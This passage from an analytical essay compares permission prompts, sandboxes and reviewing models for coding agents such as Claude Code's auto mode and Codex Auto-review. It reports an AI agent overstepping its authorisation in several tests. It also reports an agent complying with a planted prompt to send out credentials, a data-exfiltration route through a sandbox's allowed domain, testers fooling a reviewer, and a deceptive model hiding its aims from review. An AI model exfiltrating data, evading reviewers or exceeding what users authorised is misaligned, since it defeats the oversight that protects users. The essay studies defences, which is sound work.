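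Users can also ask for confirmation in plain words. If someone in `auto` mode types "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewing model blocks deployments until the user lifts the condition, even if the agent concludes that the condition has been met. But the reviewing model finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, so the instruction can be lost when the harness shortens a long conversation to save space. A rule in a settings file remains after the conversation is shortened.

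### Choosing what still needs a prompt

Ask rules are useful only if someone chooses them well. Three good criteria are whether the user can undo an action, whether it affects other people, and whether it exposes sensitive data. Most entries in Anthropic's default block list for `auto` mode fit at least one of these criteria, though Anthropic wrote the list for a reviewing model and didn't organize it this way. Anthropic also advises against using `auto` mode as a replacement for review of sensitive operations.

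The list covers force pushes and the destruction of files that existed before the session, but not ordinary edits in the project folder, because those edits are easier to reverse. Whether an action can be reversed often depends on more than the command used. For example, `git commit --amend` rewrites the latest commit, or saved change, in a project's history. By default, the reviewing model blocks it if the agent didn't create that commit during the session, or if the commit has already gone to a server where colleagues may have copied it. The agent can freely reword the message of a commit it has just made and not yet sent to a server.

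The reviewing model may allow one action and block another that looks almost identical because the second affects other people. It lets an agent delete the exact jobs it started earlier in the same session, but blocks a command on a shared computing cluster that would also delete other users' jobs. It also blocks the agent from merging a proposed code change that no human has approved, because the merge affects everyone who works on the code.

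Whether sensitive data should be shared often depends on who will receive it. One entry covers outgoing messages that contain sensitive details the user did not authorise for that recipient. This fits the bookkeeper's case, since she authorised sharing the bakery's figures only with the bakery and did not authorise sharing her other clients' figures with anyone.

Here is how she might apply the three criteria to 100 actions in an ordinary week. The counts are illustrative.

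| Action | Times a week | Can she undo it? | Affects others? | May expose sensitive data? | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft | 60 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reply to a colleague without an attachment | 30 | No | Slightly | Rarely | No |
| Send an attachment outside the firm | 6 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete messages permanently | 3 | No | Possibly | No | Yes |
| Write to every client | 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

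Ten actions in 100 need a confirmation prompt, including the one that would send the wrong attachment. Whether an action needs a prompt depends on more than one factor. The user can't unsend a reply to a colleague, for example, but she lets the assistant send it without asking because a mistake would do little harm.

Sometimes it is better to change how an action works than to ask a person to confirm it. If the mail program holds outgoing messages for ten minutes, the bookkeeper can cancel a bad one, so fewer messages need a prompt beforehand. The delay helps only if she checks the outbox in time. It is a short version of the cooling-off period that Saltzer and Schroeder prescribed.

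### Whether the list grows until people stop reading

Critics can reply that lists like this only get longer. Each incident gives someone a reason to add an entry, and hardly anyone gets credit for removing one. Eventually the user is again answering so many prompts that approval fatigue returns. Anthropic's own list gives this objection some support, since it has more than 40 entries, five of them added in versions 2.1.257 and 2.1.261.

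Even a very short list of actions that require confirmation can annoy people. Claude Code has a check that makes it ask before deleting the user's home folder, even in bypass mode. The same check also flags some commands that contain no deletion, when the harness can't determine how the shell will interpret them. Anthropic now offers a setting that turns these prompts off in bypass mode, but recommends it only for isolated environments whose contents are expendable.

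However, a long list of rules about rare actions may interrupt the bookkeeper less than a single rule about a common one. In her week, the rule about writing to every client produces one prompt, while a rule about replies to colleagues would produce 30. She would do better to limit prompts rather than rules, say to ten a week, and once she reaches the limit, add a rule only if its prompts matter more than those they would replace. The rule about colleagues would produce three times the limit by itself, so she would clearly have to leave it out.

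Deciding which rules to drop is harder, because a long run of approvals is weak evidence that a rule is unnecessary when mistakes are rare. If one outside attachment in 1,000 is wrong, the chance that 100 in a row are all correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. The run has to reach about 3,000 before that chance falls below 5%. At six attachments a week, this would take the bookkeeper nearly ten years, even if she noticed every error. A vendor could learn much faster by pooling the records of many users. One person has a better reason to drop a rule when mistakes become less serious, for example because the mail program adds a way to withdraw a sent file.

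She can also answer several confirmation requests at once without making them vague. The European rules let one code cover a batch of payments if it is specific to the total amount and the named payees. Similarly, the assistant could hold the week's six outside attachments and show them together, each file beside its recipient. She would then be interrupted once instead of six times, and the mismatch may be easier to spot when the bakery's line shows a file for all clients and the other five lines each show a file for one. However, an invoice that is ready on Monday might not be sent until Friday.

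## The case for confining the agent and asking only at the boundary

The bookkeeper could sort her week into five kinds of action, but a coding agent may run hundreds of shell commands in a session, many of them scripts nobody has seen before, and few people would sort those by hand. Confinement avoids most of the sorting. Someone sets which files and network addresses the agent can reach, the agent works freely within those limits, and the harness asks for confirmation only when a call needs something outside them.

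A sandbox limits the damage from harmful calls, including those a prompt would miss. In the earlier illustrative figures, a call has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, a harmful call loses $10,000, and a prompt catches 13.6% of harmful calls. The expected loss per call is then $10 with neither safeguard and $8.64 with a prompt. If a sandbox confines the call to one project folder, and we assume the worst outcome is $500 of lost work, the expected loss falls to $0.50. Adding a prompt inside the sandbox would save about seven cents more, far less than the $0.50 it costs to interrupt someone. The argument fails wherever a call can do expensive damage without leaving the sandbox.

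### How the operating system enforces the limits

*Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes the mechanism, which Wiesen worked on at OpenAI. The harness has the operating system start each command with fewer rights than the user has. When the program tries to write a file or open a network connection, the operating system refuses the request if it exceeds those rights. Any program the command starts inherits the same limits, so a test script can't escape them by launching a second program.

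Windows had no ready-made sandbox that suited Codex, so OpenAI built one. Limiting network access was the hard part. The first version changed programs' connection settings, but a program that ignored them could still get online. OpenAI then ran the commands under a separate Windows account and had the firewall block that account's outgoing traffic, so the limit now applies even to programs that ignore the settings.

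On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox gives a command no direct network connection. Traffic can leave only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each hostname against a list of allowed ones. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the sandbox, argues that file limits and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, an agent influenced by an attacker could send out any private key it can read. Without file limits, it could break out of the sandbox and regain network access.

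### Why the text of a command matters less

An allow rule matches only a command's text, so it has no effect once the program has started. Suppose a project's tests contain a faulty cleanup step that deletes files in the user's home folder. If a rule allows `npm test`, the tests run and delete the files. In a sandbox limited to the project folder, the same command runs, but the operating system blocks the deletion, whichever program attempts it. Anthropic says in its sandbox documentation that the boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

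Sometimes neither the person nor the model recognizes a malicious prompt. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that told it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. In 25 repeats, Claude complied 24 times. The instructions came from the user, so the model had little reason to suspect an attack. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access work in such a case. Although Anthropic tested only one prompt and was arguing for containment, a block on unknown addresses works however plausible the request sounds.

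In that exercise, the network limit would have mattered more than the file limit, at least with the default settings, because Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read the whole computer, including credential files, unless someone lists the files to protect.

### One task under Codex's default settings

Codex's usual preset gives the agent a writable workspace and no network access. The agent can also read files almost anywhere and write in temporary folders. OpenAI keeps a few folders inside the workspace read-only, including `.git`, where git stores the project's history, so the agent can change the code but can't erase its saved versions. It also needs approval to save a new version. If a folder isn't under version control, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode.

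Suppose a developer asks Codex to fix a bug in how a program reads dates, and the fix needs a package that isn't on the machine.

| Step | What it needs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Read the source file and the failing test | Read access | Runs |
| Edit the source file | Write access in the workspace | Runs |
| Run the tests, which report the missing package | Permission to start programs in the workspace | Runs |
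| Download the package | Network access | The sandbox blocks it, and Codex asks |
| Run the tests again | Permission to start programs in the workspace | Runs |

The developer answers one prompt, compared with three in the similar task Giri and Raina described. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes routine steps like the other four as staying "within the boundary you already approved". The developer has consented in advance to a set of possible effects and doesn't have to foresee the commands that produce them.

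Approving the remaining prompt can grant more than it seems to. In the version that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* tested, Codex first tried a command inside the sandbox and, if that failed, asked to run it again outside. Approval lifted the file limits for that command as well as the network limit. Because installing a package can run code that came with it, a developer who meant only to allow a download also gave the installer the full rights of their account.

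There are narrower ways to allow the download. The developer can turn on network access inside the Codex sandbox with a list of permitted domains, so that the installer can reach the package registry but stays confined. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness prompts the user about the unfamiliar host while the command waits inside the sandbox, and a plain "yes" allows access to that host for the rest of the session. Codex's cloud version installs packages in a setup phase with network access, then removes the stored secrets and goes offline by default before the agent starts. This approach works only for packages that someone listed beforehand.

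### How many prompts disappear

Anthropic's internal testing in 2025 found that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, a figure the company repeated in May 2026. Cursor reported in February 2026 that its sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two companies counted different things in different products, so the difference between the figures is weak evidence of which sandbox is better. Fewer interruptions save users' attention, but neither figure measures how much harm the sandboxes prevent. Claude Code's sandbox is also off by default, so the 84% reduction applies only to people who turn it on.

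Vendors disagree about how much confirmation should remain. Docker's sandbox runs Cursor's agent without approval prompts by default. NVIDIA recommends manual approval for new network connections, with narrow lists of allowed destinations to reduce the number of prompts. Zed, another code editor, blocks writes outside the project and all network requests by default. When its agent asks for more access, it specifies the access and gives a reason.

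Turning on a sandbox can also disable an existing allowlist. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company built a sandbox rather than a very granular allowlist. In the forum thread *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled*, a user complained that the list had stopped working, and the reply confirmed that sandbox mode doesn't apply it. The user was on Windows, where, according to Cursor's log, it could block direct network traffic only on a best-effort basis. Someone in that position no longer has individual commands checked against the list, and the sandbox may be a weaker boundary than they expect.

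In Claude Code, allow rules still apply when the agent is sandboxed, and they can let a command run outside the sandbox. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. If an allow rule matches the command, the second run is approved without a prompt. A person who wrote the rule to skip a routine prompt has therefore also skipped the prompt for leaving the sandbox. They can prevent this with an ask rule for unsandboxed runs or a setting that disables the retry.

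An ask rule for a specific command, such as `git push`, triggers a prompt even in the mode that normally runs sandboxed commands without asking.

### The upkeep a sandbox needs

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. The post was introducing an alternative to sandboxing, but Anthropic's sandbox documentation supports the complaint. The container program docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Most database drivers can't connect from inside it, even to an allowed host, and neither can git over SSH on macOS. The usual remedy is to exclude the command from the sandbox, which lets it run with the user's full access.

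Windows has a built-in sandbox for apps whose needs are known in advance. Wiesen writes that OpenAI rejected it for Codex because the agent uses shells, package managers, build tools and any other programs it decides it needs. The developer in the example couldn't have listed the missing package before the tests showed it was missing.

Too many requests at the boundary recreate approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that repeated offers to run failed commands outside the sandbox push people to turn it off. OpenAI tries to limit requests to its own staff with a network policy that allows expected domains, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones (*Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, 2026). It also lets certain commands run outside the sandbox without approval, such as those that only view proposed code changes on GitHub. A well-run sandbox thus still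 needs standing approvals, though for fewer commands.

### Holding file changes for review

A sandbox offers little protection for the files the agent is supposed to work on. Anthropic warns that an agent can still modify a project whenever the project folder is writable. Git can restore committed versions, but not uncommitted work or files excluded from version control.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes solving this in the filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files. It presents YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that sits between the agent and the real files.

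- **Staging.** YoloFS holds every change in a separate area. The agent sees its changes as if they were real, but the original files stay as they were until the user reviews the result and accepts or discards it. The agent can't accept its own changes.
- **Snapshots.** After each command, YoloFS records the state of the files and shows the agent what the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier state and try another way.
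- **Progressive permission.** Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS can stop a program at the moment it tries to open a sensitive file and ask the user. The answer can become a rule for that file or folder, whatever command touches it next. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies the access.

Suppose the agent builds a project, and one of the project's packages contains a malicious script that reads the user's private login key. A prompt before the build would show only an ordinary build command. YoloFS lets the build start, then prompts the user for permission before the program can read that key.

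The researchers tested this with 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Ordinary Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of them and asked the user in one. Codex asked in all 11 whether to run the command outside its sandbox, but the prompt didn't reveal the damage. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in eight tasks. In the other three it accepted the changes as normal. In one of these, it noted that a deployment script had deleted the source folder but assumed this was expected. The original files were intact in all three, so a user could have rejected the changes.

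A further 112 simple file tasks measured how often each product interrupted the user.

| | Tasks completed | Prompts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS halved Claude Code's permission prompts but did no better than Codex, so an ordinary sandbox that asks at the boundary can save the user as much attention. The advantage of YoloFS is in what the user sees and can undo. YoloFS asks about the file being edited, whereas Codex, even for a small text replacement, showed a script several lines long and offered a standing approval for the editing command, which would have covered edits to any file.

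No people took part in either test. A program answered the prompts in the 112 tasks and always allowed the action, and nobody reviewed the changes left over from the three tasks the agent got wrong. The 11 projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, so a deleted file stood out. After a long session on a large project, the final review could cover hundreds of files, and a tired user might accept it as readily as a prompt.

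### Email, payments and cloud services

Staging works because changes to the real files can be delayed, but an email reaches the bakery as soon as the assistant sends it. A sandbox on the bookkeeper's computer wouldn't prevent this, because it would have to let the assistant reach the mail service. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, and connected tools such as an MCP server for email run outside it.

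A permitted address can allow more than its owner intended. Claude Cowork's sandbox has to let traffic through to Anthropic's servers, and an outside researcher showed that an attacker could use that route to take files from the user's workspace, even though every part of the sandbox worked as designed. Anthropic now accepts only requests that carry the session's own credentials, and it advises treating each allowed domain as permission to do everything a program can do there.

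Confinement can extend to some remote services if the service, or something between it and the agent, enforces the limit. An agent with a read-only database account can't damage the records, whatever command it runs. The web version of Claude Code keeps the user's git credentials outside the sandbox and sends each push through a proxy, which adds the credentials only after checking that the push goes to the branch set for the session.

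For the bookkeeper, a similar proxy could restrict the assistant to known clients or cap a payment at €500. It would still let through the wrong attachment to the bakery or a €400 payment to the wrong supplier, so somebody has to check such calls before they run.

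## The case for giving the confirmation to a second model

A second model can check each call instead of a person. It can read the call before it runs, with the recipient and the attachment filled in, and block it if the user wouldn't have wanted it. This allows a separate decision on each call, which an access limit can't provide, without interrupting anyone.

A reviewing model checks the two-hundredth call as carefully as the first, and it is available at any hour. In the test with paid testers that Anthropic commissioned, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. A separate reviewer is also better placed than the agent to judge the agent's calls. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent optimised to finish a task is under pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle, whereas a reviewer with a single narrow job is easier to test and improve.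 This arrangement still follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that a lock should need two keys, because a second model must approve the call.

The costs change too. A reviewing model makes c, the cost of asking, very small. But it sometimes blocks harmless calls, and the agent then has to find another way. If f is the share of harmless calls it blocks and b is the cost of each such block, the review is worthwhile when:

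p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × b

This estimate uses the earlier illustrative chance of harm, 1 in 1,000, and assumes that a review by a second model costs one cent and a mistaken block costs a dollar. In March 2026 Anthropic measured a catch rate of 83% and a false-block rate of 0.4%. At those rates, the review pays for itself if a harmful call would lose more than about $17, compared with about $3,700 for a prompt to a person with a 13.6% catch rate. The argument is very strong if those rates hold, but outside researchers have measured much worse rates on harder cases.

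### How auto mode reviews a call

In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, comes after the harness's ordinary rules. Anthropic documents the following order, with some exceptions.

1. The harness applies the user's deny, ask and allow rules, except that auto mode sets broad allow rules aside.
2. Reads and searches run without review, and so do file edits in the working directory, apart from some protected locations.
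3. The reviewing model checks the rest, including most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and the launch of subagents.
4. If it approves the call, the harness runs it. If it blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way.

Anthropic exempts project edits from review because people can inspect them later through version control and because reviewing them would slow routine coding. The exemptions narrowed slightly on September 23, when, according to Anthropic's release notes, read-only and sandboxed shell commands also began to wait for review in sessions where the reviewing model runs on the company's servers.

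The reviewing model reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. The harness removes the agent's own prose because Anthropic wants the decision to rest on what the agent did, not on its explanation. If an agent wants to cancel a job on a shared cluster and says the job belongs to the user, a reviewer that read this claim might accept it even if the agent had only guessed.

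The harness also removes tool results from what the reviewer sees, so that the reviewer can't follow instructions an attacker may have planted in a web page or file. The agent does read these results, so a separate check scans them first and adds a warning if something looks like an attempt to take over the session.

Anthropic also tested the reviewing model with other inputs. The model did worse on a test of overreach when it also read the agent's messages and the tool results. With only the tool calls to read, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

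With so much text removed, the reviewing model can't always tell whether an action is justified. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewing model can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Similarly, in the bookkeeper's case, the reviewing model would see her request and the name of the attached file. A name like `all-clients-balances.xlsx` would reveal the mistake, but if the file were called `september.pdf`, the stripped transcript might not show what it contained.

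Anthropic has since restored some facts that the harness can collect without relying on the agent's claims. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the harness runs `git status` and passes on the result. It also checks whether a push is going to a public or private repository.

Subagents need extra care because they receive their instructions from the main agent, where a user's message would normally appear. A task that the main agent thought up itself would look like a user's request. The reviewing model therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while it can still see the user's real messages, and later checks the subagent's actions and report.

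### Two stages and a way back to the person

The review has two stages. In the first, the model outputs only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most calls pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags a call, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Anthropic published these results in March 2026.

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
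|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Harmful calls missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Harmful calls missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through roughly five more of the 52 overreaching actions. This trade-off makes sense because harmful calls are rare. If ten calls in 10,000 are harmful, the first stage alone would block about 850 harmless ones. Both stages together would block about 40 harmless calls and eight harmful ones. Five blocks in six would still be mistaken, so the mode is usable only because the agent can retry after a block and the session continues.

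The 17% is the most informative of these figures because it comes from real mistakes. But it rests on only about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and the harness prompts the person again. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. In scripted runs, where there is nobody to ask, Claude Code originally ended the process. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now skips the blocked action and continues with the rest.

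This fallback helps when the reviewing model lacks some fact about the user's systems, or when an agent keeps trying to reach the same harmful result. It doesn't catch calls that the reviewing model wrongly approves, because those never reach a person.

### Codex reviews only at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a second Codex agent answers the requests that would otherwise have gone to the user, while the first agent keeps the same sandbox limits on files and network access. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The second agent doesn't review commands that run inside the sandbox, and it reviews nothing under the approval policy `never`.

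Trębacz and colleagues illustrated the effect in April 2026 with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four denials the agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user, whereas manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions.

OpenAI made the opposite choice from Anthropic about what the reviewer should read. Its reviewer receives the agent's visible updates and the tool outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and can run read-only checks. It could therefore see that "job abc123" came from a search of the cluster, but it also reads text that the agent or an attacker may have shaped. The two companies tested their reviewers on different actions, so their published results don't show which choice is better.

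OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It caught 99.3% of synthetic attacks that used planted instructions to run code or steal data. That rate fell to 90.2% when the test also covered destructive deletions and tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to matter. The 90.3% is hard to compare with Anthropic's 83% because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real.

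The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's own users had approved, which shows that it seldom blocks requests that users would approve. This is weaker evidence of good judgement, because those users may have been approving by reflex.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review | Kiro's "Approve for me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most calls other than reads and project edits | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and other calls that need approval | Calls that no rule covers |
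| When it is unsure | Approves or blocks | Approves or denies | Asks the person |
| After repeated blocks | Prompts the person after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Ends the turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews | Prompts the person after 3 steps in a row with a block |

Kiro's reviewing model, which comes from Anthropic, can allow an action, block it, or, in unclear cases, refer it to the user. Giri and Raina report that over one week of internal use at Amazon, about 97% of reviewed actions went ahead or were otherwise settled without the user, about 2% went to the user, and the model blocked under 1%. This is a sensible use of the user's attention, because a reviewing model often has to infer what the user meant, and the user can answer that directly. Giri and Raina give no catch rate, so it isn't clear how often Kiro's model refers the right actions.

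### Seeing the danger and misjudging consent

Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that auto mode had missed. In most of them, the reviewing model had correctly identified the danger, such as a force push or a deletion, but treated the action as authorised by the user. One user had said "clean up the PR", which doesn't mention overwriting a branch's history. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

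The reviewing model applies a general permission from the conversation too broadly, which is the same mistake as setting up a settings file to treat access to a tool as approval of every use. Anthropic's rule that an approval must name the dangerous detail, such as the branch, is meant to prevent this mistake.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", made in an environment where similar jobs belong to other tickets or other people. The wording of each request determines which targets the agent may act on. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode and checked every change it attempted.

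| Changes the agent attempted | Number | Unauthorised but allowed | Authorised but blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project file edits, which skip review | 93 | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |
| Calls that the reviewing model checked | 160 | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| All | 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

More than a third of the changes never reached the reviewing model. The test environments kept their records of jobs and stored files inside the project folder, so editing a record counted as changing the job or file itself. In an ordinary code project, most such edits would be easy to reverse, so the 70.3% is a fairer measure of the reviewing model than the 81.0%.

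The reviewing model performed badly, letting through most of the unauthorised calls it saw and blocking nearly a third of the authorised ones. Auto mode completed 32.8% of tasks safely, compared with 29.7% in bypass mode, a difference of four tasks. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figures with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. They also tested the April version, and Anthropic has since changed both the reviewing model and its rules. They interpret the gap between their figures and Anthropic's as a sign that error rates depend on the workload. Within their own test, the miss rate showed no clear trend as requests became vaguer.

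Other models can judge permission well when it is written down. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) held the action fixed and changed only the evidence that it was authorised. For instance, a refund is permitted while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden once the manager withdraws it. A reviewer that always approves or always refuses gets half the cases wrong.

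Two of the eight set-ups tested judged all 160 cases correctly. One was Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that reasoned before answering, and the other was gpt-oss-safeguard, an open safety model from OpenAI. The others did worse, and Qwen3Guard, which screens for harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. Neither auto mode nor Auto-review was among the eight, but the two perfect scores suggest that thin evidence may explain part of the consent error. A reviewing model in a coding session has to work from a few casual sentences, whereas the user answering a prompt knows what they meant.

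Adding more reviewers can prevent wrong approvals, but it can also block permitted requests. On a second set of 1,215 requests, drawn from public examples of access policies, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one. When Jing and colleagues required gpt-oss-safeguard to agree as well, that error disappeared, but the pair refused 171 more requests that the policies permitted.

They also found that a high block rate can hide a reviewer that doesn't work. When they asked a smaller Qwen model for a detailed written justification, it failed to produce a usable decision in at least 117 of the 160 cases. Each failure stopped the action, so the model would have looked excellent if they had counted only the harm prevented.

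Auto mode gives great weight to the user's instructions. *Ajar* (2026), another independent test of agent defences, normally prompted the agent to make a call through its system prompt, the developer's background instructions. When the same instruction came in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call it was shown. This is mostly how a mode built around consent should behave, but it becomes a weakness when someone has deceived the user, as in Anthropic's exercise with the employee and the malicious prompt. For the worst of those cases, Anthropic has a category of hard denials, which the reviewing model is not supposed to approve even at the user's request. The category includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination.

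### Harm that the command doesn't reveal

A reviewing model can also judge consent correctly but, like an allow rule, miss harm that isn't apparent from the command's text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and rebuilds the program but in one project also deletes the source code and its history.

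Researchers tested auto mode inside Claude Code with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewing model, so the results reflect the design of auto mode more than the model Anthropic uses in it. Across 682 tasks, 14.8% ended in harm under auto mode, compared with 19.7% for the same agent with no approval step. In 102 tasks where a tool did hidden damage, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%. Some of each difference may come from the harness, because the runs without approval used the researchers' own software instead of Claude Code.

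The proposed alternative, Caper, offers a cleaner comparison, since it was also run inside Claude Code with the same two models. Caper first runs the command in an isolated container with no network. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and where the command tried to connect, then gives the reviewing model a short report. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state.

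| Share of tasks ending in harm | Auto mode | Caper in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| 682 general tasks | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| 102 tasks with hidden damage | 62.7% | 6.9% |

Only the approval step changed, so auto mode's poor result on hidden damage came mainly from a lack of information. Telling the reviewer to be stricter would not have helped much. In the researchers' own harness, a reviewing model that read the whole conversation but no report blocked 61.8% of harmless tasks that looked identical to the dangerous ones, compared with 1.0% when it had the report.

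Wu and colleagues tested their own system, partly on a benchmark they had extended to include damage hidden inside tools, and they ran each task only once. Their method also depends on undoing the trial run, which is impossible with an email to the bakery. The nearest equivalent would be to show the reviewing model the contents of the attachment, which auto mode currently withholds to keep planted instructions away from that model.

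### Tests with planted instructions

Anthropic also hired outside firms to attack auto mode. Anthropic reports that one of them, the British AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewing model's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In the part of the test that used attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

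A second firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with hidden instructions meant to make the agent leak data or commit fraud. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. But auto mode had almost nothing to catch, because attacks on recent Claude models succeeded on average only 0.09% of the time in bypass mode, which has no reviewer.

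The same test gives better evidence for Codex's design than for Anthropic's. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when it had full access and no reviewer, so Auto-review and the sandbox together prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison, so the current figure may be different.

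### The comparison of flagged sessions

Laboratory tests can't show how much harm occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic tried to measure this using Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

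Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those under manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under auto mode. The rate was lower under auto mode at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so the comparison could mislead if the safety systems flag the two modes at different rates. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each end in serious unrequested harm. If the systems flag 1,000 of the manual sessions, the harmful ones make up 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 of the auto mode sessions, perhaps because attempts that the reviewing model blocked also look suspicious, the share is 2.4%. Auto mode could therefore produce the published result without preventing any harm. Anthropic's article doesn't give the number of flagged sessions in each mode, so a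 reader can't rule this out.

Users also chose their own modes, because auto mode was an optional preview in May and June. People may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as the engineer at Gusto does for production systems. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review were equally good. People could also have chosen auto mode for long unattended jobs with more opportunities for mistakes, which would make auto mode look worse. The grading model also had to decide what the user had asked for, which is the judgement that reviewing models most often get wrong.

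The comparison still has some value because it covers real sessions and the difference is large. Anthropic could improve it by using its own change of default setting. In August many users moved to auto mode without choosing it, while Enterprise customers stayed on manual approval for some weeks longer. Comparing all sessions in the two groups, before and after the change, would remove much of the selection bias.

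### From an option to the default

| Date in 2026 | Status of auto mode |
|---|---|
| March 24 | Research preview on the Team plan |
| July 10 | Available to all Claude Code users |
| August 14 | Default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| After September 24 | Default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan |
| Last week of October | Planned start as the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans |

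Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presented the mode as a safer alternative to running without approval prompts. Within about six months, auto mode had replaced manual approval as the normal way to start. Anthropic's staff had switched earlier, and Willison reported that two of them told him almost everyone at the company uses it.

Manual approval is still the starting mode for scripted runs, SDK programs that set no mode, and sessions in organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. People who had already chosen another mode keep it, although Claude Code may show them a prompt once about switching. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), if a downloaded project's settings file specifies auto mode, Claude Code ignores both that value and the mode in the user's own settings, and starts the terminal session in the built-in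 default. For most terminal sessions that default is now auto mode anyway. Other values in the project's file, such as `plan`, do take effect. Amazon leaves Kiro's version of auto mode off by default, and Codex sends requests to its reviewer only if a setting enables this.

Both large vendors warn against relying on the reviewing model alone. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure, and that someone who reads every prompt carefully would arguably be worse off with it. In August, when it announced the new default, it still advised users to review high-stakes production changes themselves. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. They add that Auto-review offers no protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims, which could make a harmful request look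 harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed.

Anthropic's advice was easier to follow when people had to turn auto mode on, because they had at least considered the choice. Now a user who wants to approve production changes personally has to remember to switch modes or write an ask rule beforehand. Claude Code tells new terminal users about this in a one-time notice at the top of their first auto mode session.

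## Whether people catch harmful actions at the prompt

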